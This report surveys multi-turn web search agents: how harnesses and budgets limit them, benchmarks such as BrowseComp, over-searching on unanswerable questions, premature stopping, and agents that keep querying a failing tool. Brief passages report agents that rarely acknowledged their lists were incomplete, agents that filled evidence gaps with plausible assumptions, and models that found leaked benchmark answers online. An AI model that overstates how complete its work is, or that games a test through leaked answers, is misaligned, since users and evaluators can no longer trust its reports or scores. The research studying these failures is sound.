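# Search agents that gather information over several turns: when they stop, what limits them, and how their summaries fail

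## How a search agent works and what limits it

A search agent is a language model that calls search and reading tools several times before it answers a question. Google, OpenAI and other companies offer such agents as research assistants. The model itself only reads and writes text. An ordinary program called the harness runs the searches, gives the model the results and enforces the operator's limits. With a longer limit on searching, the share of a hard set of web questions that one current model answers rises from about a third to nearly nine in ten.

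### The loop

The harness gives the model the question, some instructions and a list of tools. The model reasons in writing and then issues a tool call, such as a search query. The harness runs the query and appends the results to the text. The model then rereads the whole text, including its own earlier reasoning, and either issues another call or writes an answer. A turn is one model response plus the results of its tool calls, and a trajectory is the full record of a run. Google's *Build with Gemini Deep Research* describes much the same cycle, in which the agent writes queries, reads results, looks for gaps in its information and searches again.

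The model retains nothing between responses, so it must re-read the text of the search each time. When it writes its twentieth query, it can use the third only if the third is still in that text. The text's maximum length, called the context window, is measured in tokens (words or fragments of words).

A run ends when the model writes an answer instead of making another call, or when the harness cuts it off. The stopping rule is whatever determines when the search ends. It usually combines the model's judgement with a numeric limit set in a configuration file.

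In the older arrangement, a program searches once with the user's question and pastes the documents it finds into the prompt, and the model answers. Yen, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in the Maze* that simple factual questions need at most a few retrieval steps, because a single source tends to hold the answer. Retrieving only once works badly when the right second query depends on the results of the first. One of OpenAI's published sample questions asks for a fictional character who sometimes addresses the audience, got help from selfless ascetics in his backstory, and had a television show of fewer than 50 episodes between the 1960s and the 1980s. The answer is Plastic Man, and to find it a searcher more or less has to guess candidates and check each against the clues.

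OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models, ran several of them on questions of this kind. In a November 2026 snapshot of its *BrowseComp* page, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort got 35.8% right with a budget of one turn, 66.5% with five and 89.0% with 25. With just one search of the question, run before the model began, it got 11% or 12% right, depending on the search engine, though those runs used medium reasoning effort and so aren't directly comparable.

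### Two early systems

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to browse through typed commands. The model could search with Bing, follow a link, scroll, find a phrase on a page, or quote. Quoting saved an extract from the current page, with the page's title and domain, as a reference for the answer. Browsing continued until the model issued a command to end it, reached the maximum number of actions (100 in the evaluations), or collected the maximum total length of quotations. Invalid commands had no effect but still counted as actions. When browsing ended, the model had to write an answer from the question and its quotations if it had at least one quotation.

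WebGPT started every step with a fresh context that held the question, the visible part of the current page and a few other details of the current state. This context was the model's only memory of earlier steps. It kept the text short, but the model could no longer see passages it had read and not quoted when it wrote the answer. People preferred the best version's answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time. That version wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one that a separate scoring model ranked highest, so the figure overstates how well a single run performs.

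In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) instead kept the whole record in the model's context. They showed Google's PaLM-540B six worked examples and had it repeatedly write a thought, take one action and read the result. Each thought planned the next step or extracted something from the last result, without affecting anything outside the text. The tools were deliberately weak. One action returned the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia page, one found the next sentence containing a given string, and one submitted the answer.

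On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia, this agent got 27.4% exactly right, against 25.7% for the same agent without the thoughts. But PaLM reasoning from memory, without searching, got 29.4%. Yao and colleagues stopped each run after seven steps because they found that more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended in a correct answer took seven. When a run produced no answer, they used a majority vote among 21 answers from memory, and this combination reached 35.1%. Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a single run on the harder questions in use today often takes hundreds of searches.

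### Limits, and what happens when a run reaches one

An operator can limit a run by the number of turns or the number of tool calls, and published descriptions often blur the two. The limits are equivalent only when each turn contains one call, as Yen and colleagues assume when they define their budget. A model that makes five parallel calls per turn uses up a 20-call budget in four turns. OpenRouter labels its settings as 1, 5 and 25 turns but enforces them as a budget on tool calls. In a sample run it published, the single available step contained two searches.

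A single turn can involve many operations. Yen and colleagues tested Search-o1, an agent that fetches every page a search returns. Counting both searches and page fetches, it averaged 9.5 operations with a limit of one turn and 46.9 with a limit of five.

The context window limits how many tokens the model can take in at once, and a separate budget limits the total for the whole run. Steel.dev, a site that tracks agents' scores, lists Claude Opus 5 with a total budget of 10 million tokens and compaction at 200,000, meaning that the trajectory is replaced by a shorter text whenever it reaches that length. A harness can also cap the length of what it carries forward, as with WebGPT's limit on quotations or a maximum length for a summary.

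Raising one limit does little if the agent is constrained by another. Yen and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3 on 300 questions in a ReAct-style harness whose search tool returned ten full web pages at a time. The agent scored 4.3% with one call allowed and 7.0% with ten, compared with 17.0% for o3 without tools. The higher limit made little difference because the agent averaged only 2.8 calls before it stopped, and most of its failures came from a full context window. Search-o1 condenses the pages before the main model sees them, and nearly all of its failures came from running out of tool calls. A higher limit might well have helped there, though each extra search is expensive.

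When a run reaches a limit, the harness can force an answer, as WebGPT's did, or fall back on the model's memory, as Yen and colleagues' did when the context window overflowed. It can also return nothing, which scores zero. In OpenRouter's one-turn run on the Plastic Man question, for example, the two searches returned many candidates, but the run ended before the model had named any of them. If the limit is the context window, the harness can compact the trajectory and let the search continue, or discard the history outright. These choices affect scores, since a forced answer sometimes earns credit for a lucky guess.

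The limit can change which model looks better. The figures below come from OpenRouter's runs, which used Perplexity as the search engine and high reasoning effort.

| Search budget | Claude Opus 5: correct | Cost per question | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 turn | 35.8% | $0.14 | 46.3% | $0.20 |
| 5 turns | 66.5% | $0.51 | 65.2% | $0.29 |
| 25 turns | 89.0% | $0.99 | 82.4% | $0.50 |

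Sol leads Opus 5 by ten points with one turn and trails it by almost seven with 25. The runs covered different numbers of questions (573 for Opus 5 and 632 for Sol at the largest budget), and the models saw only excerpts from search results, never full pages. Still, both gaps are large, and testing at a single budget would not have shown the reversal.

### What thirty turns cost

Because the model re-reads its trajectory on every turn, the amount it reads grows much faster than the number of turns. Suppose the initial prompt has *P* tokens and each turn adds *d* tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results. On turn *k* the model reads the prompt plus everything from the *k* − 1 turns before it, or *P* + (*k* − 1)*d* tokens. Over *n* turns this adds up to

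*nP* + *d* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

If the prompt is 2,000 tokens long and each turn adds 3,000, a model that runs for 30 turns reads the prompt 30 times, for 60,000 tokens, and re-reads the growing record for another 3,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 29) = 1,305,000. The total is 1,365,000 input tokens, nearly fifteen times the 92,000 tokens in the final trajectory. A total token budget therefore allows very different amounts of searching depending on whether re-read text counts toward it.

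Sixty turns would require 5,430,000 tokens, about four times as many as thirty turns. But with a context window of 128,000 tokens, that run could not be completed without shortening the text. The prompt leaves 126,000 tokens, enough for 42 additions of 3,000. The practical limit is a little lower because the model's answer must also fit in the window.

Caching makes the re-reading cheaper. The provider stores its computation for text it has already processed and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* lists the model's prices as $0.60 per million input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. In the 30-turn example, the input would cost about 82 cents without caching. If the provider charges full price for each token once and the cached rate afterwards, 89,000 tokens are billed at full price and 1,276,000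 at the cached rate, for a total of about 24 cents. Neither total includes the cost of the model's output.

The saving matters more with expensive models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists $10 per million input tokens, with separate rates for reading from and writing to the cache. At the full rate, the same 30 turns would cost $13.65 in input alone. Caching does not enlarge the context window, and compaction reduces the saving because the provider must process the rewritten history as new text. Caching also complicates comparisons between papers. Yen and colleagues exclude cached input from their token counts, which therefore understate how much their agents read.

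Time also limits search agents. Most agents call their tools one after another (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026), so running time grows in proportion to the number of steps.

### The questions researchers use

HotpotQA, released in 2018, tests whether an agent can chain a few lookups. Each question requires combining facts from two or more Wikipedia passages, for example by finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Its weakness is that language models have seen most of Wikipedia in training, as Chen, Ma and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper on a newer test. PaLM's better score without search in 2022 is consistent with this. A correct answer on HotpotQA may therefore be weak evidence that the agent searched well.

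OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025 to test persistence in searching the open web. It has 1,266 questions on subjects from entertainment to geography. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that human writers made the questions hard to solve, with short, easily verified answers, and confirmed that the models of the time, including an early version of OpenAI's research agent, could not solve them. According to Yen and colleagues, people also checked that each question takes more than ten minutes of searching. A second model usually grades the agent's answer by comparing it with the reference.

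The best agents now answer more than nine in ten BrowseComp questions correctly. As of late November 2026, LLM Reference's *BrowseComp* tracker ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first at 92.1% and Meituan's LongCat-2.5 second at 91.9%. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Several agents working together can score higher than one. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% in a multi-agent setup. Small models score much lower, though DR-Tulu2-4B, an open model with only 4 billion parameters, reaches 44.6%.

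The order of the top scores means little. With 1,266 questions, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points either way on a score near 92%. The harnesses also differ. Kimi K3.1 Pro had up to 500 steps and compaction at 200,000 tokens, while LongCat-2.5 had up to 1,024 rounds and a harness that discarded the history at 256,000 tokens. Such differences can change a model's score by almost ten points. Steel.dev reports that Qwen3.5-397B scored 78.6% when its harness discarded the full history and 69.0% with a simpler context-folding method. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) also reports that answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and GitHub issues, where a searching model can find them.

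BrowseComp also tests only searches that end once the agent finds a single answer. *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant item in collections of legal, medical and other documents. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 64.4% on F1, which penalises both missed and wrong items. Agents running in OpenAI's Codex harness rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had looked at less than half of the collection.

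The live web is poorly suited to controlled experiments because pages change and search companies do not disclose how they rank results. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, therefore built a fixed collection of documents for a subset of the BrowseComp questions. They gave o3 each question with its answer and had it look for pages supporting every clue. They then dropped questions with missing evidence or pages they could not download. Student annotators checked the remaining 1,005 questions, and 830 were kept. To find distractors, the researchers split each question into about seven simpler queries and collected Google's results. The collection contains 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 pieces of evidence and 76 distractors per question.

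The fixed collection lets researchers change only the search engine. GPT-5 scored 55.9% with BM25, a classic keyword method, and 70.1% with a neural search model, and its average number of searches fell from 23.2 to 21.7. With the same change, Claude Sonnet 4's score rose from 14.3% to 36.8%. On the live web, differences of that size would be easy to mistake for differences between agents.

BrowseComp-Plus is probably somewhat easier than BrowseComp, the benchmark it was built from, because questions tended to be dropped when neither o3 nor the annotators could assemble the evidence, even knowing the answer. The standard search tool limits agents by showing only the first 512 tokens of each document. For 13.5% of the questions, none of the documents that contain the answer include it in those first 512 tokens.

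## Searching too much and stopping too soon

A model that decides when to stop can over-search, making searches that cannot improve the answer, or stop prematurely, answering before the evidence supports an answer. BrowseComp is a poor benchmark for studying over-searching. Real users sometimes ask questions that nobody can answer, but every BrowseComp question has an answer, so an agent that keeps searching may still find it.

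### Questions with no answer

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Some ask about things nobody knows, such as who won the 2030 World Cup. Others rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?") or leave out something essential, as in "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could refer to the country or the US state. The right response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which includes correcting the premise or asking what the user meant.

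The researchers took the unanswerable questions from existing datasets and removed by hand any that a search might now answer, such as one about the death of a television character who was still alive when the dataset was made. They matched the rest with answerable questions of similar meaning and length. Then they ran nine models, including OpenAI's o4-mini and the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, with and without a search tool. The tool returned three 100-word Wikipedia passages per call, and a model could call it up to ten times. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses. On a sample of 100 responses to unanswerable questions, it agreed with a human annotator 84% of the time.

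With search, the models' average score on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, and every model gained at least ten points. But they abstained on fewer of the unanswerable questions, 47.7% instead of 54.7%. (The paper reports these changes as 24.0% and 12.8%, which are relative changes.) Much of the drop in abstention comes from one weak model, Hermes3-3B, which abstained 60.8% of the time without search and 27.5% with it. The average for the other eight fell only from 52.7% to 50.2%. Seven of those eight abstained less often with search, so the effect is probably real, but for competent models it is small compared with the gain on answerable questions.

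### What each extra search buys

To compare such gains with their cost, Xie and colleagues use tokens per correctness: the total cost of a set of questions divided by the number of correct responses, counting a proper abstention as correct. The cost of one question is

generated tokens + 0.25 × input tokens + 500 × number of searches.

Suppose a model answers ten questions without searching, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each. The total per question is 225, so with five correct responses the measure is 2,250 / 5 = 450. If the model instead searches twice per question, reads 2,000 tokens and writes 300, the total per question is 1,800, made up of 300 for writing, 500 for reading and 1,000 for searching. With seven correct responses, the measure is 18,000 / 7, or about 2,570. If a third search per question adds 1,000 tokens of reading but no more correct responses, the measure rises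 to 25,500 / 7, or about 3,640.

The measure rose both times, although the first two searches were useful and the third was not. A rise is therefore weak evidence of over-searching unless correctness has also levelled off. In a separate experiment with o4-mini's own search tool, it did level off:

| Most searches allowed | Correct responses | Tokens per correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
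| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Raising the limit from three to 19 roughly doubled the cost and did not improve results. Over the whole range of limits, the abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%, which offset part of the gain on answerable ones.

The weight of 500 per search looks like a mistake. Xie and colleagues derive it from prices of $0.60 per million output tokens and $5 per thousand searches, but at those prices a search costs as much as about 8,300 output tokens. The measure therefore understates the cost of systems that search a lot.

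The researchers also measured waste more directly by removing searches from the end of runs that had produced a correct response and checking whether the model still responded correctly. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question on these runs when 0.36 would have been enough. That is 70% too many, but only one wasted search for every four questions. Waste may be a bigger problem in agents designed for long searches, such as the deep research version of o4-mini, which used about 38,900 tokens per correct response.

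### Why search results discourage abstention

When a question is answerable, a model that relies on retrieved text can find the fact it was missing. But few documents mention that a question has no answer, so a search on an unanswerable question tends to return something that resembles an answer, and the model uses it. When asked to list two dragons that a cotton rat can eat, GPT-4o-mini without search pointed out that dragons are mythical. After one search, it named the Australian and Chinese water dragons, two lizards that eat rodents.

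Xie and colleagues call a document negative evidence if it indicates that the question cannot be answered. Only 13% to 22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions were negative evidence. The six models in this test abstained on 89% to 99% of questions when all the retrieved documents were negative, and on 16% to 20% when all of them supported some answer. The two groups contain different questions, however, and those with only negative documents may be easier to recognise as unanswerable. When the researchers added ten artificial negative documents per question to the collection, abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. The search engine may have ranked those documents too low for the models to retrieve them, so it remains unclear how much negative evidence helps by itself.

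Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable had a larger effect. It raised abstention to 60.2% and cut tokens per correctness by about a quarter, but lowered accuracy on answerable questions by 1.5 points.

The habit of answering can also build up over a conversation. The researchers asked up to eight other questions before the one they scored. When the earlier questions were answerable, GPT-4o-mini abstained less on the last one as the conversation got longer, but when they were unanswerable, abstention held steady or rose slightly. This fits language models' tendency to continue whatever pattern is in their context. Tokens per correctness rose in every version of the test, but this is weaker evidence because longer conversations take more tokens to re-read anyway.

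### Answering before the evidence is in

Premature stopping is harder to measure because someone has to decide when the evidence was sufficient. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced SeekBench for this purpose in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* and applied it to 28,493 trajectories from agents based on Qwen-2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-mini labelled search results as sufficient if the answer seemed to be present, and as clear if they were not vague and did not mix up several possible subjects. Results counted as good evidence only if they were both sufficient and clear.

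The paper gives two very different figures for how often agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, answer without good evidence. In an appendix, it reports that they answered before reaching good evidence in 76.5% of runs. In the main results, 35.3% of their runs ended in an answer without ever reaching good evidence, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. The two figures for trained agents should be close, because a run ends when the agent answers. The lower one is safer to cite because the paper breaks it down by agent, from 22.6% for Search-R1 to 46.1% for DeepResearcher. Training also raised the share of runs that reached good evidence but never gave an answer, from 3.0% to 8.5%.

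The labels are rough. Trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with evidence labelled good and 8.4% of the time without it, so most answers based on "good" evidence were wrong. One likely reason is that the labelling model was given the search query but not the user's question. For example, a page can fully answer the query "who directed this film?" when the user wanted to know where the director was born.

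In *HALT*, Roh and Han (2026) used a stricter test and also checked whether further searching would have helped. They listed the facts needed to answer each question, and a small verifier model checked whether the retrieved sentences supported all of them. Their 7-billion-parameter agent nearly always stopped before its limit of eight rounds. On 51% to 79% of questions, depending on the dataset, it stopped with at least one required fact unsupported. When they forced it to continue on 511 such questions from HotpotQA until every fact had support or it ran out of rounds, its score rose from 16.2% to 32.3%. This is the most direct evidence of premature stopping in these studies, because it compares the same questions with and without the extra searching. A 3-billion-parameter version had the opposite problem and searched until its limit on 78% to 88% of questions.

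Some models stop for reasons largely unrelated to the evidence. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied this in simulated medical interviews, where a model read a doctor's questions and a patient's answers one pair at a time and decided when there was enough for a diagnosis. The original model rarely chose to stop at any point in the conversation. After ordinary fine-tuning on examples of when to stop and when to continue, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The paper shows this pattern in three example conversations, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is, and models may behave differently in web search.

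*CaRT* addresses this problem by training on pairs of nearly identical conversations. In one, the last exchange raises a separate model's success at diagnosis by at least 50%, and the correct decision is to stop. In the other, a less informative exchange takes its place, success falls below 30%, and the correct decision is to continue. Both conversations are the same length, so the model can't use length to tell them apart. On 102 test conversations, training on these pairs raised the share of correct decisions from 56.7% to 84.9%. The full method, which also trains the model to explain its decision, scored only 66.3%, although the explanations made its stopping less erratic.

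All of these agents are small by current standards, but stronger ones also stop early. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores designed to steer them towards worse purchases. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the hard set, the agent stopped on the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product instead of the best one. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in software documentation. In 33.1% of 1,267 submissions, agents missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with plausible assumptions.

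### When the agent already has the evidence

In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested whether agents recover from their own wrong answers. They first recorded the wrong answers each model gave from memory on BrowseComp-Plus, then ran the agents with and without the wrong answer in the conversation as a tentative guess. Even when they put the page with the right answer at the top of the first search results, Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model with 30 billion parameters, opened a decisive source in only 38% to 46% of runs. In another version, they put the decisive passage directly into the agent's instructions, so it didn't need to search.

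Nemotron often searched anyway. In 19 of 51 runs it used all 20 rounds and then returned no text when the harness asked for a final answer without tools, so forcing an answer at the limit did not help. The model could use the passages, since it answered correctly in 93 of 104 attempts when it had the same passages and no search tool.

With the passage supplied, Qwen3.5, an open model of similar size, answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs and made about half as many searches as usual, so the failure may be specific to Nemotron or its settings. The test covered only 26 questions, and no person independently checked that the passages were sufficient.

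A larger experiment without search tools showed that an earlier error can lower accuracy even when the evidence is present. Pagadala and colleagues counted evidence as complete if the passages contained the answer text, which doesn't guarantee that they supported every step of the reasoning. Given such passages, Nemotron was right 73.2% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 57.2% when its own wrong answer appeared earlier as a confident statement, and to 40.3% when the user insisted on that answer. The larger gpt-oss-120b fell from 94.9% to 82.4% when the user insisted, and it declined to answer more often than it agreed with the user.

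### Fixing the conditions in advance

One remedy is to list, before the search starts, what the agent must find, and to let it stop only when it has found everything on the list. HALT does this from outside the agent and checks the retrieved sentences, which avoids the wrong stops that a faulty summary can cause. Using required facts from the datasets' annotations, it cut the 3-billion-parameter agent's searches by 20% to 45%, and scores changed by at most 1.5 points.

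Those annotations are part of the answer key, though, and a real user could not supply them. When a model wrote the list from the question alone, scores mostly held up but the savings were smaller. One reason may be that the second fact often depends on the first, which the agent has not found yet. The main tests also used small pools of text that were sure to contain the evidence. When the agent searched all of Wikipedia, HALT confirmed every required fact on only 2.4% of the questions in one dataset, so it almost never signaled the agent to stop.

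In *Don't Stop Early*, Choubey, Huang and colleagues (2026) let the agent set its own conditions for stopping. Their system at Salesforce writes reports about customer companies for sales staff. Before researching a customer's organisation, for example, the agent lists what it must find out, such as key roles and reporting lines, then searches until it judges that it has found everything on the list. Without these conditions, the number of public web searches fell from 327 to 224, and the share of checklist questions with a detailed, usable answer fell from 82.1% to 73.7%. The test covered ten customers. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the conditions themselves and how much from searching almost 50% more, and telling the agent to search for longer might have achieved some of the same gain.

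Dong, Lin and Ding (2026), in *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning*, instead have the model judge after each round whether it has enough evidence. It looks for gaps and conflicts in the evidence so far, then answers or searches again, and it can abstain if important gaps remain when it reaches the limit. The model doesn't have to predict what a search will turn up, but a lenient model can lower its standard to fit what it found. In their ablations, the system's gains came mainly from the way it structures and stores evidence. *SeekerGym* (2026) offers a partial check on such self-assessment. After statistical calibration, a model's estimate of how complete its findings were became a usable stopping signal. Judging the evidence correctly may still not be enough. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) reports that agents with a failing search tool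 rarely act on their own judgment that the results are useless.

The studies also disagree about when an agent needs evidence. Under Xie and colleagues' definition, an agent that already knows the answer should not search. SeekBench would count the same agent as having answered too soon, although it excludes questions that agents could answer without searching. This difference affects many BrowseComp questions. *LiveBrowseComp* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can answer up to 44.5% of them without tools and often use search to check what they already believe. According to The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% without tools to 8.0% when it searched an index from which the supporting documents had been removed. It had abandoned correct answers because its searches didn't confirm them. A rule that requires retrieved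 support for every answer could also make agents abandon correct answers whenever the search engine misses the right page.

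## What agents do when their search tool stops helping

A search tool can fail without an error message. If its index is out of date or it misreads the query, it still returns text, and the agent has to work out from that text that searching no longer helps. One useless result settles little, because a reworded query may do better. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a formula for how quickly the case against a source builds up. Let *p* be the probability that the source contains what the agent needs, and *α* the probability that a single search finds it if so. After *k* failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

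*pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.8 and *α* = 0.5, this is 40% before the first search, 33% after one failure and less than 6% after five. The formula assumes that the source either works throughout or is broken throughout. If a broken source can recover, the agent should count only the failures since its last useful result, because that result shows the source was working at the time.

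In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (October 2026), Chubin Zhang, Zhenglin Wan and colleagues tested whether agents stop in response to such a run of failures.

### A search tool that fails on schedule

The researchers took questions from HotpotQA and gave each one its own collection of ten Wikipedia paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. Every question therefore has an answer, unlike the unanswerable ones on which models over-search. The agent could search the collection, look up a keyword on the current page, or finish with an answer. It could take up to eight actions, including submitting the answer, and an unanswered question counted as wrong. The basic prompt did not mention the limit or the penalty.

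When the tool failed, it returned a paragraph from some other question's collection. The researchers used six patterns of failure:

- the tool works throughout;
- it fails throughout;
- it fails for the first result, the first two or the first three, and then recovers (three patterns);
- it works twice and fails from the third result on.

An agent that gives up at the first failure does badly when the tool would have recovered, and one that never gives up does badly when the tool would not recover. The overall score is an average that gives the six patterns equal weight.

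Four of the seven agents were ordinary open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the larger Qwen3-32B. The fifth, Search-R1, was trained with reinforcement learning to search. The other two were Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Most ran on 300 test questions, and Sonnet 5 ran on 100.

After an agent received a search result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked the copy whether the result was useful. They recorded its one-word reply and discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the search. They asked another copy for the probability that the agent would succeed if it kept searching and the probability that it would succeed if it answered now. They could then compare these answers with what the agent did next.

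### Telling evidence from the clock

An agent that answers after five useless results may be reacting to those results, or it may always answer at its sixth action regardless of what it has seen. When a tool fails from the start, these two behaviors look identical because the run of useless results grows by one at every step. The researchers' first measure compared how often agents answered after four or five failures with how often they answered after one or two, so it could not tell the behaviors apart. A simulated agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50.

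The second measure, the time-matched contrast Δ, compares histories of the same length. In one group, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the other, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful, so its current run of failures is shorter. Δ is the share of histories in the first group where the agent answers next, minus the same share in the second, averaged over decisions after three to six results.

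Suppose an agent has seen four results. In 200 histories it judged all four useless, and it answered next in 60 of them (30%). In another 100 it had judged an earlier result useful, and it answered next in 10 (10%). The difference is +0.20. After five results, suppose it answers next in 75 of 150 histories in the first group (50%) and 10 of 50 in the second (20%), a difference of +0.30. Δ is the average of these differences, with more weight on steps where both groups are large. Here it is about +0.24.

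An agent that always answers after its fifth result has a Δ of zero, because it answers in no history from either group after four results and in every history from both after five. An agent that waits until its last action to answer also has a Δ of zero, because the measure excludes that action.

Δ has two limitations. An agent that found something useful earlier may have good reason to answer, which pushes Δ below zero even if the agent also responds to failures. The researchers therefore fitted a second statistical model to separate the two effects. Δ also misses agents that stop only after many useless results. A simulated agent set to stop after seven useless results scored zero because it always reached the eight-action limit first.

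The researchers chose Δ after seeing earlier results on the same questions, which would normally make it suspect. They then registered their predictions for Δ before running 300 new questions, and all the predictions held.

### Accurate judgments, few stops

The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most could also recognize useful results. When they first retrieved one of the two key paragraphs, most called it useful at least 77% of the time, though Qwen2.5-7B did so only 57% of the time. Search-R1 is a worse exception because it also called 89% of results from a working tool useless, so its judgments barely distinguish a failing tool from a working one.

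Once they had rated five results in a row useless, five of the seven agents each answered at most 7% of the questions. Qwen3-8B answered 1 of 292, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, Qwen2.5-7B 3 of 122, Qwen3-32B 19 of 284 and Claude Haiku 4.5 1 of 284. When the harness forced Haiku to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right, or 40%. In one run, Haiku recalled at the sixth step that a person named in the question was in a band, which would have helped it answer, but it kept searching until it ran out of actions.

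The small models, at least, were apparently not just waiting for more evidence. With 16 actions and no change to the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 16 of 300 questions when the tool failed throughout, and Qwen3-8B answered 13. The second statistical model also suggests this, since each further useless judgment lowered the small models' probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02.

The models might also have thought more searching would help. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chances of success if it continued, which may explain part of its behaviour. But Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. These estimates are weaker evidence than the judgments, because the models were told only that they had "an unspecified number" of searches left. Stopping did lead to better results for the three small models. After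 judging search useless five times, they succeeded 15% to 17% of the time if they answered and at most 7% if they continued.

A competing explanation is that models misjudge the search results. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models results that human annotators had agreed were irrelevant, so the right move was to search again instead of opening one of the pages. Most models did roughly 15% to 30% better when the results appeared as outside reference material than when the conversation showed the model issuing the query. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models lose objectivity about their own actions. But their test scores only the model's next action, so it can't distinguish a model that misjudged the results from one that saw they were irrelevant and opened a page anyway. The one-word question in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* can distinguish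 the two, and models' judgments on it were accurate, though the paragraphs they judged were much easier to dismiss.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in the decision to call a tool at all. On factual questions, four models either called a tool they didn't need or failed to call one they did need in 31% to 42% of cases. Part of the mismatch arose between a model's internal signal that it needed a tool and the call itself.

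### Five changes to the prompt

The basic prompt left out information a sensible agent would use, so the researchers added it one piece at a time. The table gives Δ for the four ordinary open models.

| Change | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
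| Stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Running count shown | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

**Permission.** The first addition permitted agents to answer from their own knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed. Qwen3-8B answered much earlier, which raised its success rate with a permanently broken tool from 0.7% to 20.0%. But when the tool failed three times and then worked, the model answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions, and its overall score fell.

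The second prompt kept the permission, stated the eight-action limit and the penalty for not answering, and added a counter of remaining actions. Budget Tracker, covered in the next section, similarly tells agents how many calls they have left. Scores rose for all four models, but when the tool was permanently broken, the three small models gave 51% to 79% of their answers at the last allowed action.

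When the researchers doubled the budget from 8 actions to 16, the small models' median answer moved from the eighth action to the sixteenth. Their tool calls roughly doubled, with no gain in success. This is probably because these models seem to answer when the counter shows that one action remains. The tool was equally broken at both points. The timing of Qwen3-32B's answers depended less on the limit, and its median moved only from the sixth action to the seventh, but it made 46% more calls, also with no gain in success.

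Next, the prompt included an instruction to stop searching after five consecutive useless results and answer from memory. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed it. The other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results.

When the budget prompt included a penalty of 0.05 points per search, against one point for a correct answer, the small models still answered at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded very differently. It answered on 98.5% of questions when the tool was permanently broken, and it scored 66.3% overall, compared with 51.8% unaided and 61.1% under the enforced rule on the same 200 questions. The comparison favors the penalty prompt because the researchers had by then fixed formatting problems that affected 4% to 5% of the earlier runs. Even so, these results give an operator who cares only about Haiku's score little reason to prefer the rule.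 When Haiku stopped searching hardly depended on the evidence, and the researchers did not test whether a longer budget would change this stopping point.

Agents might judge each result correctly but lose track of how many have failed, so the last prompt showed them their latest judgment and the current count of useless results, and asked them to weigh continuing against answering. They still did not use the count to decide when to stop. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 19.2% to 36.0%, well above its score under the enforced rule, but only because it generally answered earlier.

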